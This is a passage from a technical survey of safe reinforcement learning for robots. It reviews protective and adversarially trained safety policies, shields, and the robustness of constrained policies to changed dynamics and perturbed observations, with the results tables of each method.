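In *Protective Policy Transfer*, Yu, Liu and Turk (2020) tested this idea on simulated walking robots. They trained a task policy to run forward and a safety policy, which they call the protective policy, mainly to avoid falling. The safety policy often learned to reach a stable pose, such as standing upright. They started its training runs from states that a noisy version of the task policy had reached, because it would have to take over in such states. They randomized friction, mass and other parameters when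 training both policies.

A third network, $\psi$, estimates how well the safety policy could protect the robot after one more step of the task policy. The switching rule compares this estimate with two thresholds:

$$\text{active policy} \leftarrow \begin{cases} \text{safety policy} & \text{if the task policy is active and } \psi(o) < \kappa_{\text{task}}, \\ \text{task policy} & \text{if the safety policy is active and } \psi(o) > \kappa_{\text{protect}}. \end{cases}$$

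With thresholds of 0.4 and 0.7, for example, the safety policy takes over when the estimate drops below 0.4 and keeps control until the estimate rises above 0.7. With a single threshold, as in Recovery RL, the robot often switched back and forth between the two policies and ended up in states unfamiliar to both.

Thresholds tuned in the training simulator would favor the task policy almost all the time, because it works well there. Yu and colleagues therefore tune them in the new environment:

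1. They set both thresholds to 1, so that the safety policy is in control.
2. They lower $\kappa_{\text{task}}$ a little after each trial until the robot falls, then go back one step.
3. They lower $\kappa_{\text{protect}}$ in the same way until the robot falls again.
4. They keep the thresholds that earned the most task reward.

The search causes at most two falls, but this limit doesn't apply to later use. The published pseudocode also records each trial's reward before checking for a fall, so the search could select thresholds that caused a fall.

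For three of the robots, Yu and colleagues tested the policies in a different physics engine from the one used in training and added a delay of 8 to 50 milliseconds. They also varied a physical parameter, such as the mass of the torso or of one foot. They ran each policy on its own 200 times, for up to 1,000 steps each time, and measured how long the robot stayed safe.

| Average steps before a fall | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker2D |
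|---|---|---|---|
| Task policy | 150 | 300 | 170 |
| Safety policy | 750 | 1,000 | 970 |

On these robots, staying upright transferred much better than running. Yu and colleagues warn that this may not hold for other tasks. Standing still is a stable option for a walking robot, but a car on a motorway or an aeroplane in flight has no equivalent.

The next table gives the task reward in the new environments. The fourth robot, a simulated Unitree A1 quadruped, trained on flat ground and then had to climb low steps with weaker motors.

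| Method | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker2D | A1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protective Policy Transfer | 1,701 | 1,402 | 1,656 | 1,282 |
| Domain randomization | 402 | 290 | 1,000 | 475 |
| Domain randomization, larger bonus for staying upright | 681 | 538 | 1,339 | 551 |
| CPO | 966 | 193 | 626 | 361 |
| Same policies, thresholds from Bayesian optimization | 2,093 | 1,537 | 1,947 | 1,616 |

Bayesian optimization, a general search method, found better thresholds but caused 7 to 10 falls per robot on average. The comparison with domain randomization and CPO is less fair because those policies had no trials in the new environment. The table also combines falls and slow running in one number. Yu and colleagues count the falls during adaptation but not afterwards, so the survival times are better evidence about safety.

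### Training the safety policy against an adversary

Random parameters rarely produce the worst case. Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac (2022), in *ISAACS*, instead train the safety policy against a second policy that tries to make the robot fail. They write the dynamics as

$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t, d_t), \qquad d_t \in \mathcal{D},$$

where $u_t$ is the robot's action and $d_t$ is a disturbance, such as a gust of wind or an error in the model. The designer chooses the set $\mathcal{D}$ of allowed disturbances. A function $g(x)$ measures the safety margin, for example the distance to the nearest obstacle, and is negative in a failure. The safety policy tries to make the smallest margin along the robot's path as large as possible, and the disturbance policy tries to make it as small as possible:

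$$V(x) = \max_{\pi_{\text{safe}}} \min_{\pi_{\text{dist}}} \min_t\, g(x_t).$$

This is a zero-sum game, because one side's gain is the other's loss. If $V(x) \ge 0$, the safety policy can avoid failure whatever the disturbance does. The value obeys the equation

$$V(x) = \min\Big\{ g(x),\; \max_u \min_{d \in \mathcal{D}} V\big(f(x,u,d)\big) \Big\}.$$

The disturbance responds to the robot's action at each step and can change between steps, so the game covers shifts during an episode as well as constant ones.

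Suppose the braking car is travelling at 10 m/s and the disturbance can lower friction from 0.8 to 0.4. The car's best action is full braking, and the adversary's best reply is the lowest friction, so the car needs 12.7 m to stop. The value is 2.3 m when the obstacle is 15 m away. It is negative at 10 m, although the car would stop in time on a dry road.

Exact solutions are practical only for systems with up to about six state variables. ISAACS approximates the solution with three neural networks: a safety critic, a safety policy and a disturbance policy. The disturbance policy updates more often than the safety policy, so the safety policy faces an opponent that has adapted to it. The safety policy also trains against disturbance policies from earlier rounds, which keeps it from specializing against a single opponent.

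Hsu and colleagues tested ISAACS on a simulated car with five state variables, few enough to compute an exact solution on a grid of 91 million cells. Safety policies trained with random disturbances or none soon became unsafe as the disturbances grew. The policy trained against the strongest adversary came close to the exact solution, but it still failed when started in 10.4% of the states from which an optimal policy would have stayed safe.

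### From the trained networks to a shield

Hsu and colleagues compared three ways to use the trained networks as a shield. Each one checks the task policy's action and switches control to the safety policy if the action fails the check.

| Check | The shield accepts an action if | Safe runs |
|---|---|---|
| Critic | The critic's value is not negative | 94% |
| Simulated game | The safety policy then survives a simulation against the learned adversary | 99% |
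| Reachable sets | The robot then avoids failure under every allowed disturbance | 100% |

If the learned adversary is weak, the simulated game can cause the shield to accept unsafe actions, because the safety policy avoids failure too easily. The reachable-set check, which doesn't use the learned adversary, simulates the safety policy without disturbances and adds a controller that steers the robot back towards the simulated path. It then calculates a region around each point of the path that contains every state the disturbances could produce. If no region touches a failure state, the shield accepts the action. As in model predictive shielding, a poor safety policy only makes the shield more conservative.

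With a 50-step forecast, the guarantee covers the next 51 steps, or about five seconds. Each later action that passes renews it. A permanent guarantee also requires the robot to reach an invariant state, as in Bastani's method. Both guarantees hold only if the real disturbances lie in $\mathcal{D}$ and the robot knows its state exactly.

The tests started from 395 states where the safety policy could withstand the worst disturbance but the task policy alone would have failed. The 100% result therefore leaves out states that the safety policy couldn't handle. The reachable-set check was more cautious than the simulated game. Raising the critic's threshold from 0 to 0.05 brought that check to 100% too, but an engineer would have to tune the threshold for each robot.

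*Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2026) uses the same adversarial reinforcement learning to build another kind of filter, the control barrier function, which limits how quickly a system may approach danger.

### MAGICS and the pulling test

Training two opponents together can go round in circles, with each policy undoing the other's progress. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *MAGICS*, address this by changing how the critic learns. Let $L$ be the critic's error, $\omega$ its weights, and $\theta^*$ and $\phi^*$ the weights that the safety and disturbance policies would adopt in response. The critic follows the full derivative

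$$\frac{dL}{d\omega} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial \omega} + \Big(\frac{d\theta^*}{d\omega}\Big)^{\!\top} \frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} + \Big(\frac{d\phi^*}{d\omega}\Big)^{\!\top} \frac{\partial L}{\partial \phi},$$

while ordinary training uses only the first term. The extra terms account for how both policies will react to a change in the critic. Wang and colleagues proved that training converges to a local equilibrium, at which no small change helps either side. The proof requires training to start close enough to the equilibrium, and the disturbance policy to learn sufficiently faster than the safety policy. It doesn't show that the policy found this way is safe.

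In a simulated game, a controller had to swing up a pendulum and balance it while an adversary pushed against it. With the learning algorithm A2C, controllers trained with MAGICS won 67% to 79% of games, depending on the adversary, and controllers from ordinary adversarial training won 53% to 60%. With SAC, which the robot version also uses, MAGICS controllers won 63% to 81% and the others won 60% to 80%, so the advantage was small.

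Wang and colleagues then compared MAGICS with ISAACS on a physical Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot. Both methods trained their policies for 1.5 million steps in the same simulator, with pulling forces of up to 50 newtons. On the robot, each safety policy ran inside a shield that used the critic's value, while a person pulled the robot from different angles. The robot stayed up for the full 25-second test with MAGICS, despite a peak force above 120 newtons, but fell with ISAACS under a peak force of less than 120 newtons.

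The MAGICS robot withstood a force more than twice the largest in its training, so a learned safety policy can work well outside its disturbance set. But Wang and colleagues don't report the number of repeated trials, and a person pulling by hand can't apply the same forces twice, so the timing or angle of a pull could have affected the result. The test is promising, but it gives no failure rate and only weak evidence that MAGICS is better than ISAACS.

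### Separate adversaries for safety and reward

A robot can resist every attack on its safety and still fail at its task, so Li, Hu and colleagues (2023) use two adversaries in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dual Robustness*. One tries to cause a safety violation and the other to lower the reward. Their algorithm, DRAC, trains a safety policy to find the states from which the robot can stay safe under the worst disturbance. The task policy seeks reward inside this set but may not take actions that lead out of it. Outside the set, it only tries to reduce the violation.

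In practice, the task policy maximizes

$$Q(x, u, a_{\text{perf}}) + \lambda(x)\, Q_h(x, u, a_{\text{safe}}),$$

where $Q$ estimates future reward, $Q_h$ estimates the smallest future safety margin, and $a_{\text{perf}}$ and $a_{\text{safe}}$ are the disturbances that the two adversaries choose. This resembles a Lagrangian method, but the penalty weight $\lambda(x)$ depends on the state and rises to its upper limit where safety is no longer possible. The task policy acts alone in the tests. DRAC therefore uses its safety policy to shape training and doesn't switch to it when danger is near.

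Li and colleagues tested DRAC on a cart-pole, a racing car and a two-legged walker, with five training runs each. On the cart-pole, an adversary could push half as hard as the controller. SAC-Lagrangian, the penalty method applied to the algorithm SAC, stayed safe without an adversary but not with either adversary. DRAC stayed safe in all three conditions and earned more reward than SAC-Lagrangian even without an adversary. A version of DRAC without the reward adversary also stayed safe throughout, but earned considerably less reward.

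The attacks came from the adversaries DRAC had trained against, which gave it an advantage. SAC-Lagrangian had never trained with disturbances. A new adversary trained against the finished policy might find weaknesses that the old ones missed. Li and colleagues include a method with an adversary but no safety constraint, and methods with a constraint but no adversary. They don't include a Lagrangian method trained against a safety adversary, so the results don't show how much the separate safety policy adds to adversarial training.

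### A guide that protects a learning student

A safety policy can also protect an agent that is still learning in the new environment. In *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Zubia, Simão and Jansen (2025) first train a safety policy, the guide, in a simulator without giving it a task. The guide earns a bonus for moving around, because otherwise it could stay safe by doing nothing. A new policy, the student, then learns the task in the target environment, where the dynamics differ. The student chooses the actions until the first cost occurs, and then the guide takes over. While costs are too high, the student also earns a reward for imitating the guide.

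This rule reacts only after an unsafe event, whereas the critic in Recovery RL predicts such events. Reacting afterwards may be acceptable if the robot only brushes against an obstacle, but not if a single event can destroy it.

#### What the theorem guarantees

Zubia and colleagues proved that a sufficiently robust guide stays safe in the target environment. Let $P^0$ be the simulator's dynamics and $\mathcal{U}$ the set of possible target dynamics. The theorem requires a guide that meets the cost limit under all dynamics within a distance

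$$\delta = \max_{P \in \mathcal{U}} \| P^\dagger - P^0 \|$$

of the simulator, where $P^\dagger$ is the target's dynamics translated into the simulator's states. The two environments must share the same actions, and the target's cost limit must be at least as high as the simulator's. The set $\mathcal{U}$ must be bounded. The strongest assumption is that the designer can map each target state to a simulator state without losing any information that affects future costs.

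The result follows almost directly from the definition of $\delta$, the distance to the most different target dynamics. A guide that is safe at every distance up to $\delta$ is safe in all the target dynamics. The theorem doesn't give the size of $\delta$ or a way to train such a guide, and if $\delta$ is large, such a guide may not exist. It also covers only a guide that acts alone, whereas during the student's training the guide takes over in states that the student's actions have led to.

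#### Comparing kinds of disturbance

Zubia and colleagues tried three ways to make the guide robust: mixing its actions with random noise, mixing them with those of an adversary that sought high costs, and rewarding it for varied actions (entropy maximization). They trained guides for three navigation tasks with a small wheeled robot, then scaled the robot's mass and friction by factors from 0.5 to 1.5, in 64 combinations. The table shows each guide's cost in the worst combination. For random and adversarial actions, this is the result for the best of six disturbance strengths.

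| Disturbance in training | Task 1 (cost limit 5) | Task 2 (cost limit 8) | Task 3 (cost limit 25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 805 | 863 | 537 |
| Random actions | 2 | 91 | 90 |
| Adversarial actions | 39 | 211 | 166 |
| Entropy maximization | 594 | 551 | 878 |

Random noise gave the lowest costs, but the first task was the only one in which a guide met the limit in every combination. The ranking is uncertain, because Zubia and colleagues trained one guide per setting and warn against comparing disturbance strengths using these data. Results vary widely between neighboring strengths. In the third task, the worst-case cost was 635 at noise level 0.06, 90 at 0.12 and 725 at 0.17.

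Robust guides didn't always protect students well. Zubia and colleagues compared each student's cost in its first epoch of 2,000 steps with that of a student learning from scratch. They tested 14 guides in each of the three tasks, which gives 42 cases for each type of student:

- With a student that chose its actions deterministically, apart from added noise, the guide lowered the cost under all 64 dynamics in 40 cases.
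- With a student that chose its actions at random from a learned distribution, the guide raised the cost under at least one of the 64 dynamics in all 42 cases.

One guide for the first task had a worst-case cost of 3.2 when it acted alone. When it was paired with the random student, the cost in the worst dynamics was almost three times as high as without a guide, probably because the guide had learned to be safe along its own paths but not in the states where it takes over from a student. Yu and colleagues trained their protective policy from states the task policy had reached, which addresses this problem.

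The kind of disturbance mattered much less for the students than for the guides. For deterministic students, guides with random noise lowered the cost by 75% to 92% on average over the 64 dynamics, guides with an adversary by 79% to 89%, and guides without any disturbance (from the entropy series, with the bonus set to zero) by 72% to 91%.

In a full training run on the second task, the robot was 50% heavier and had half the friction. With a guide trained on random noise, the combined agent was safe almost from the start and collected more reward early on than it did with a non-robust guide. Nearly safe transfer is therefore possible under difficult dynamics, but the 42 cases suggest that it depends heavily on the student.

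### Trials on physical robots

A physical robot's dynamics and sensors both differ from the simulator's. Lin, Peng and Bansal (2024), in *One Filter to Deploy Them All*, built a shield for the Unitree Go1 that handles both differences. The shield models the robot as a simple vehicle with a position, heading, forward speed and turning rate. It counts any departure from this model, such as slipping feet, as a disturbance.

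Lin and colleagues use a network to estimate the value of the same kind of game as in ISAACS, but it learns from solved games instead of by playing. They generated 1,000 environments with random obstacles and disturbance limits, solved the game numerically in each, and trained the network to reproduce the solutions. Its inputs are distances measured in 100 directions by a laser sensor (LiDAR), the robot's position and heading, and the current disturbance limit.

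The shield estimates the disturbance from the robot's recent movement:

$$d \approx \frac{x_{\text{measured}} - x_{\text{predicted}}}{\Delta t}.$$

If the robot should have walked 2 m in two seconds but moved only 1.6 m, the disturbance is −0.2 m/s. The shield collects such estimates over two seconds, drops the most extreme fifth, and sets the limit at the absolute value of the remaining estimates' mean plus two standard deviations. A robot on slippery ground therefore gets a wider safety margin within a few seconds, without new training.

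The network can also be wrong, so Lin and colleagues add a fixed margin of 0.49 m. They chose it so that the network overestimates safety by more than the margin in at most 1% of their simulated validation data. Lowering that share to 0.1% would have required a margin of 0.99 m, which would block many narrow passages. When the value falls to 0.49 m or less, the shield looks for the speed and turning rate closest to the planner's command that keep the robot safe under the worst allowed disturbance. If no command meets this condition, the shield picks one that violates it least.

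Because the shield changes only the speed and turning commands, it works with different controllers without retraining. Lin and colleagues combined three planners, including a human operator, with three walking controllers. They illustrate eleven settings in which the robot stayed safe, including narrow corridors, rough ground, moving obstacles, and an operator who tried to cause a collision. This is good evidence that one shield can serve many controllers, but weak evidence of a low failure rate, since even eleven independent runs without a failure would be compatible with a true rate of 24%.

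Such successes also don't show whether the shield handled changed dynamics or wrong observations. The robot calculates its position from LiDAR scans, so if it walks 1.6 m instead of 2 m, the disturbance estimate is the same as if its calculated position were off by 0.4 m. The shield becomes more cautious in both cases, but not when the LiDAR fails to detect a glass door, because the robot still moves as predicted.

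The pulling test is similarly ambiguous, although the robot used no camera or LiDAR. The pull changed the dynamics, but the real motors, joint sensors and motion sensors also differed from the simulated ones. The robot with the ISAACS policy may have fallen because the policy handled the force badly or was more sensitive to sensor noise. The physical trials of SPiDR can't separate these causes either.

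An experimenter could separate the effects of changed dynamics and perturbed observations by changing one at a time. Strapping a known weight to the robot while external cameras supply accurate positions would test changed dynamics. Removing the weight and adding a known error to the readings would test perturbed observations. A third set of trials would have to combine both changes, as the braking example showed.

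## Perturbed observations: constrained policies without a shield

In a simulator, an experimenter can test wrong observations separately from changed dynamics by altering the policy's input and leaving the physics alone. Liu and colleagues did this with constrained policies on simulated robots. The policies met their cost limit when the observations were exact, but small, deliberately chosen observation errors raised their cost to many times the limit.

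### Tempting policies and the cost limit

A policy is tempting if it earns more reward than the best policy within the cost limit, so every tempting policy breaks that limit.

Tempting policies also push the optimal policy right up to the limit. Suppose the limit is 5, a safe policy earns a return of 500 at an expected cost of 2, and a tempting policy earns 620 at a cost of 182. An agent can use the tempting policy in a random 1 of 60 episodes and the safe one in the rest. Its expected cost is then

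$$\tfrac{59}{60}\cdot 2 + \tfrac{1}{60}\cdot 182 = 5,$$

and its return is 502. The mixture meets the limit and earns more, so the safe policy wasn't optimal. The same trick improves any policy whose cost is below the limit, which means that an optimal policy must have a cost of exactly 5. The proof needs an agent that can make a random choice at the start of an episode and remember it, but Liu and colleagues note that in most environments ordinary policies can reach the limit exactly too.

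An error that raises the return of an optimal policy $\pi^*$ also makes it unsafe. If

$$J(\pi^* \circ \nu) > J(\pi^*),$$

the policy acting on perturbed observations is tempting, and its cost must exceed the limit. This holds only if the perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ is large enough for some error to raise the return.

Trained policies are rarely exactly optimal. Those in the experiments had average costs between 0 and 4.6 under a limit of 5, so most had some slack in expected cost. But a robot can have slack in its average cost and almost none in its speed or position. Suppose a car earns reward for speed, and each step above 1.5 m/s costs 1. A good policy might hold the car at 1.48 m/s and incur no cost. If the speed reading is 0.05 m/s too low, the policy speeds up to 1.53 m/s, which earns more reward but makes nearly every step unsafe.

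### Five kinds of perturbation

Liu and colleagues compared five ways of choosing the false observation, all with the same budget for each task:

- Random noise picks it uniformly from the permitted range.
- The maximum action difference perturbation changes the policy's action probabilities as much as possible. Researchers had used it to lower reward in ordinary reinforcement learning.
- An adaptive version does the same, but only in the tenth of states with the highest predicted cost.
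- The cost-raising perturbation leads the policy to the action with the highest predicted cost.
- The reward-raising perturbation leads it to the action with the highest predicted reward.

The cost-raising perturbation solves

$$\nu_{\text{cost}}(s) = \arg\max_{\|\tilde s - s\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \tilde s)}\big[Q_C(s, a)\big],$$

where $Q_C$ is a learned estimate of future cost. The policy receives the false state $\tilde s$, but $Q_C$ uses the true state $s$, because the action takes effect there. The reward-raising version replaces $Q_C$ with an estimate of future reward.

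Both require access to the policy's network and the learned estimates. They are also approximations, since $Q_C$ predicts future cost as if all later observations were correct. The chosen error is the worst if only one reading is false, but a different sequence of errors could do more harm over a whole episode.

### Results on six robot tasks

The tests used a car, a drone and a four-legged robot called Ant, each with two tasks. Run rewards speed along a corridor and assigns a cost for leaving it or exceeding a speed limit. Circle rewards travel around a circle that extends beyond the safe area. Liu and colleagues trained PPO-Lagrangian with five random seeds per task and tested each policy for 50 episodes. The perturbation budget was 0.05 for the car and 0.025 for the other robots. The table shows the average cost per episode, for which the limit was 5.

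| Task | No error | Random noise | Action difference | Adaptive version | Cost-raising | Reward-raising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 0.16 | 16.7 | 0.04 | 3.7 | 184.0 | 184.1 |
| Drone-Run | 0.0 | 20.5 | 48.3 | 1.8 | 79.0 | 78.8 |
| Ant-Run | 1.3 | 2.2 | 7.1 | 2.5 | 65.6 | 120.7 |
| Car-Circle | 1.3 | 29.6 | 4.9 | 21.9 | 38.6 | 89.2 |
| Drone-Circle | 4.6 | 14.3 | 42.0 | 29.0 | 24.1 | 20.0 |
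| Ant-Circle | 4.5 | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.3 | 67.4 | 80.6 |

The cost-raising and reward-raising perturbations pushed cost to at least four times the limit in every task. In Car-Run, where an episode lasts 200 steps, cost rose from 0.16 to about 184. Return also rose, from 561 to 625, so the perturbation was effective and stealthy.

The reward-raising perturbation increased return in four of the six tasks. It lowered return by 34% in Car-Circle and by 83% in Drone-Circle, although cost still rose in both. Drone-Circle was the only task in which the action difference perturbation raised cost the most. Episodes that ended early may have limited the cost under the stronger perturbations, an effect that Fan and colleagues later observed on the same task.

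Perturbations designed to reduce reward often did little harm to safety. When Liu and colleagues chose errors that minimized return, return in Car-Run fell to 497 and cost to 0. In Ant-Circle, return fell by more than half, to 68, and cost fell to 1.2. A robot that does its task badly may never get close to the boundary or the speed limit. They reported this test for only four tasks, leaving out Car-Circle and Drone-Circle, but the results are enough to show that a tester who uses reward-reducing attacks from ordinary reinforcement learning could mistake a vulnerable policy for a safe one.

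Other algorithms have the same weakness as PPO-Lagrangian. Under the cost-raising perturbation, the average cost of FOCOPS rose from 0 to 27 in Car-Run and 31 in Car-Circle. The average cost of CVPO, which doesn't use policy gradients, rose from 0.02 to 23 in Car-Run and 98 in Car-Circle. All of these agents were single policies, and Liu and colleagues tested no shields, so the results don't show whether a shield receiving the same false observations would have prevented the violations.

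### Random noise

Random noise did less damage than the strongest adversarial errors in every task, but it still pushed cost above the limit in four of the six. Ordinary sensor error alone can therefore make a constrained policy unsafe.

*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) later measured this with many more episodes. It trained one policy per algorithm and tested each for 10,000 episodes per condition. One task was to drive a simulated car to a goal past hazards. The table shows the share of episodes with a cost above 100. Noise is scaled to the range of each sensor reading or motor command.

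| Condition | PPO-Lagrangian | PPO without a cost limit |
|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | 3.7% | 19.5% |
| 5% Gaussian noise on observations | 18.5% | 14.6% |
| 10% Gaussian noise on observations | 20.4% | 13.8% |
| 10% Gaussian noise on actions | 4.2% | 20.4% |
| Mass and friction changed by up to 25% | 3.7–4.4% | 18.2–21.6% |

Without noise, the constrained policy violated the limit about a fifth as often as the unconstrained one. With 5% observation noise, it became the less safe of the two. Action noise and moderate changes in mass or friction hardly affected its safety. The sizes of these disturbances can't be compared directly, but the table does show that a policy can pass a test with changed dynamics and fail one with noisy observations.

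The noise also sharply reduced task performance. PPO-Lagrangian failed the driving task in 10% of episodes without noise and in 83% with 5% observation noise. On a walking robot that incurs a cost for exceeding a speed limit, the same noise made agents look safer. The return of a TRPO-Lagrangian policy fell from 2,863 to −52, and its cost fell from 29.7 to 2.6 because the robot barely moved.

With 10,000 episodes, the sampling error is small, but each column describes a single trained policy. GS and colleagues also tried bounded perturbations that they call adversarial, which were generated without access to the policy's internals. On the driving task, these raised PPO-Lagrangian's violations from 3.7% to at most 4.3%, even when they altered both observations and actions. Random noise on the observations did much more damage, so a policy can pass a test labelled "adversarial" without having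 faced a strong attack.

Noise can also interfere with learning. When Gu and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 to a walking robot's observations during training, both CRPO and PCRPO earned less reward.

### A bound on the damage

Liu and colleagues proved an upper limit on the cost of any perturbation within the budget. It depends on how smooth the policy is. Let $L$ be a number such that an observation error of size $x$ changes the action probabilities by at most $Lx$, in total variation. Let $c_{\max}$ be the largest cost of one step and $p$ the largest probability of entering an unsafe state in one step. A policy that normally meets the limit $d$ then satisfies

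$$J_C(\pi \circ \nu) \le d + 2L\varepsilon\, c_{\max}\Big(\frac{1}{1-\gamma} + \frac{4\gamma L \varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big)\Big(p + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\Big).$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, $L = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.05$, $c_{\max} = 1$ and $p = 0.1$, the right side is

$$d + 0.1 \times (100 + 1{,}980) \times 99.1 \approx d + 20{,}600 .$$

The discounted cost can't exceed 100 even if every step is unsafe, so the bound excludes no possible cost. With the experiments' discount factor of 0.995, the bound is about $d + 162{,}000$, while the discounted cost can be at most 200. For the bound to fall below 100 in the first example, $L\varepsilon$ would have to be about 0.0025, a twentieth of its value there.

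The bound correctly shows that a perturbation does no harm if the error is zero or the policy ignores its observations, and it suggests that smoother policies and smaller errors limit the harm. It barely depends on how far the policy stays from unsafe states, although Liu and colleagues conclude from it that a policy should stay well away from them. Reducing $p$ from 0.1 to 0 lowers the added term by only 0.1%, because $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ is already 99. The bound is too loose to certify that a policy is safe, and a large value isn't evidence that the policy is dangerous.

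A companion result for a single false reading is more informative. With the same numbers, one error raises the expected future cost by at most

$$2L\varepsilon\, c_{\max}\Big(p + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\Big) = 0.1 \times 99.1 \approx 9.9 .$$

### Why a smoothness penalty was not enough

If smoother policies are less vulnerable, an obvious defense is to penalize a policy for reacting strongly to small changes in its input. Zhang, Chen and colleagues had used such a penalty for ordinary reinforcement learning in their 2020 work on observation perturbations. Liu and colleagues added it to PPO-Lagrangian. For each recorded state, the training program computes a perturbed version and adds

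$$\beta\, D_{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid \nu(s))\big)$$

to the training loss. The weight $\beta$ sets how strongly the policy has to choose similar actions in both cases.

In Car-Run, the penalty lowered cost under the cost-raising perturbation from 184 to 14, which was still almost three times the limit. The penalty made no real difference in Ant-Run, and in Car-Circle cost rose from 39 to 126.

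Part of the problem is that the penalty limits the size of changes in the action regardless of their consequences, and even a small change can be unsafe near a boundary. The training episodes also use correct observations, so the Lagrangian penalty weight responds only to the cost incurred without observation errors. If that cost is within the limit, nothing in training pushes the policy to leave a margin for those errors.

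Using the stronger perturbations inside the smoothness penalty caused a different problem. The reward-raising perturbation selects observations that lead to rewarding actions. The penalty then trains the policy to act in those states as it does in less rewarding ones, which teaches it to avoid reward. With this version, the drone's return in Drone-Run was 0.3, compared with 346 for ordinary PPO-Lagrangian. In Ant-Circle, the robot's return was below 1 with either the cost-raising or the reward-raising version.

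### Training on perturbed observations

Adversarial training lets the policy experience the cost of its mistakes. In each round, Liu and colleagues' method does the following:

1. It runs the policy on perturbed observations and records the reward and cost that result in the true environment.
2. It updates the policy and the penalty weight with PPO-Lagrangian, using these episodes.
3. It updates the cost and reward estimates that determine the next perturbations.
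4. It raises the perturbation budget slightly, until the budget reaches its final value.

The perturbation increases gradually because a strong one at the start could keep the policy from exploring. The recorded costs now include the effect of the observation errors, so the penalty weight rises until the policy keeps a large enough safety margin to allow for them.

The next table shows the highest average cost under any of the five perturbations, and the loss of return when the observations are correct. The policies were trained with either the cost-raising or the reward-raising perturbation.

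| Task | Highest cost, ordinary training | Highest cost, cost-raising training | Highest cost, reward-raising training | Return lost (cost-raising / reward-raising training) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 184.1 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 10% / 11% |
| Drone-Run | 79.0 | 13.5 | 6.6 | 24% / 35% |
| Ant-Run | 120.7 | 5.3 | 1.6 | 12% / 15% |
| Car-Circle | 89.2 | 9.0 | 2.2 | 40% / 39% |
| Drone-Circle | 42.0 | 11.2 | 12.3 | 56% / 49% |
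| Ant-Circle | 80.6 | 9.0 | 5.7 | 35% / 34% |

Adversarial training made the policies much safer in every task, but they stayed within the cost limit of 5 under all five perturbations in only one task with cost-raising training and three with reward-raising training. Achieving near-zero cost reduced the return by about 10% in Car-Run and about 40% in Car-Circle. The circle extends beyond the safe area, so a car that keeps its distance from the boundary probably has to leave the most rewarding part of its route.

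Some of the loss depends on the base algorithm. In Car-Circle, FOCOPS earned almost the same reward with reward-raising training (306) as with ordinary training (304), while its highest cost under the reported perturbations fell from 49 to 1.6. The ordinary FOCOPS policy was already less aggressive than the ordinary PPO-Lagrangian policy, which earned 447.

In theory, a policy that meets the limit under the worst cost-raising perturbation meets it under every perturbation within the budget. The policies trained against cost-raising perturbations met the limit under those perturbations in all six tasks, but five of them exceeded it under reward-raising ones. The search therefore didn't find the worst perturbations, and the guarantee doesn't hold for the trained policies.

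Training on random noise instead required less computation but worked mainly against random noise. Under such noise, the trained policies kept cost below the limit in five of six tasks. Under the cost-raising perturbation, the Car-Run policy still had a cost of 184.

### Errors that depend on earlier errors

A drifting sensor produces errors that resemble the previous ones and may grow over time. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TCRL*, test such time-linked perturbations. If $p_t$ is the error at step $t$, they require

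$$\|p_t - p_{t-1}\| \le \bar\varepsilon_t, \qquad \bar\varepsilon_t = \bar\varepsilon_{t-1} + \alpha \|p_{t-1}\|,$$

so the error can't jump suddenly, but its permitted change grows. The perturbation tries to lower reward and raise cost together.

Their training method, also called TCRL, estimates the worst future cost directly:

$$\underline{Q}_C(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[c(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a' \in \Omega(s')} \underline{Q}_C(s',a')\Big].$$

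$\Omega(s')$ is the set of actions the policy could take in response to any false observation within the budget. The estimate therefore allows for errors at every later step, unlike $Q_C$ in the earlier perturbations. TCRL applies the cost limit to this worst case, so it doesn't need to train an adversary. Two further constraints make the rewards less predictable over time, and so harder for an attacker to exploit.

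Xu and colleagues trained each method with ten random seeds and tested it for 50 episodes. The table shows average cost on four tasks with a ball or a car.

| Task | Ordinary PPO-Lagrangian, cost-raising | Adversarial training, cost-raising | Adversarial training, time-linked | TCRL, cost-raising | TCRL, time-linked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-Circle | 76.4 | 8.6 | 25.3 | 15.6 | 3.8 |
| Ball-Run | 10.6 | 4.6 | 29.3 | 6.6 | 1.6 |
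| Car-Circle | 25.6 | 2.7 | 2.8 | 7.6 | 2.4 |
| Car-Run | 282.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

The ordinary policy failed again, with its cost in Car-Run rising from 0 to 282. Adversarial training worked well against the cost-raising perturbation used in training, but its cost was several times higher under time-linked errors in both Ball tasks. TCRL, which was built for time-linked errors, had the lowest cost under them, while adversarial training did better than TCRL under the cost-raising perturbation in all four tasks.

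Without observation errors, TCRL's return was 7% to 17% lower than that of ordinary PPO-Lagrangian, and adversarial training's was 6% to 31% lower. An ablation suggests that the worst-case cost estimate provides most of TCRL's safety. Removing it raised cost under time-linked errors from 1.6 to 27.6 in Ball-Run and from 0.2 to 20.5 in Car-Run. Removing the constraints on rewards mainly lowered return.

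The time-linked test may be weak, because TCRL earned more reward under this perturbation than without it in all four tasks. In Car-Run, for example, it earned 900 instead of 760. Xu and colleagues attribute the increase to the policy's defensive strategy, but the perturbation was supposed to lower reward, so an 18% increase in Car-Run means it clearly did not produce the most harmful errors for this policy.

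### Attacks without access to the controller

The strongest perturbations so far relied on knowledge of the policy's network, which an outsider would rarely have. Fan and colleagues instead assumed an attacker who can't inspect the controller or try out inputs on it. The attacker can alter the observations during operation, and has a simulator for the same task and 20 recorded episodes of safe behavior, which don't have to come from the controller under attack.

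This was enough to make ordinary constrained policies unsafe. At the largest budgets, average cost rose from 0.1 to 257 in Car-Run and from 0 to 256 in Drone-Run, in episodes of at most 300 steps. In Drone-Run, return also increased with the budget, which matches the pattern of tempting policies. However, random errors were at least as harmful as the attack in 3 of 15 combinations of task and budget.

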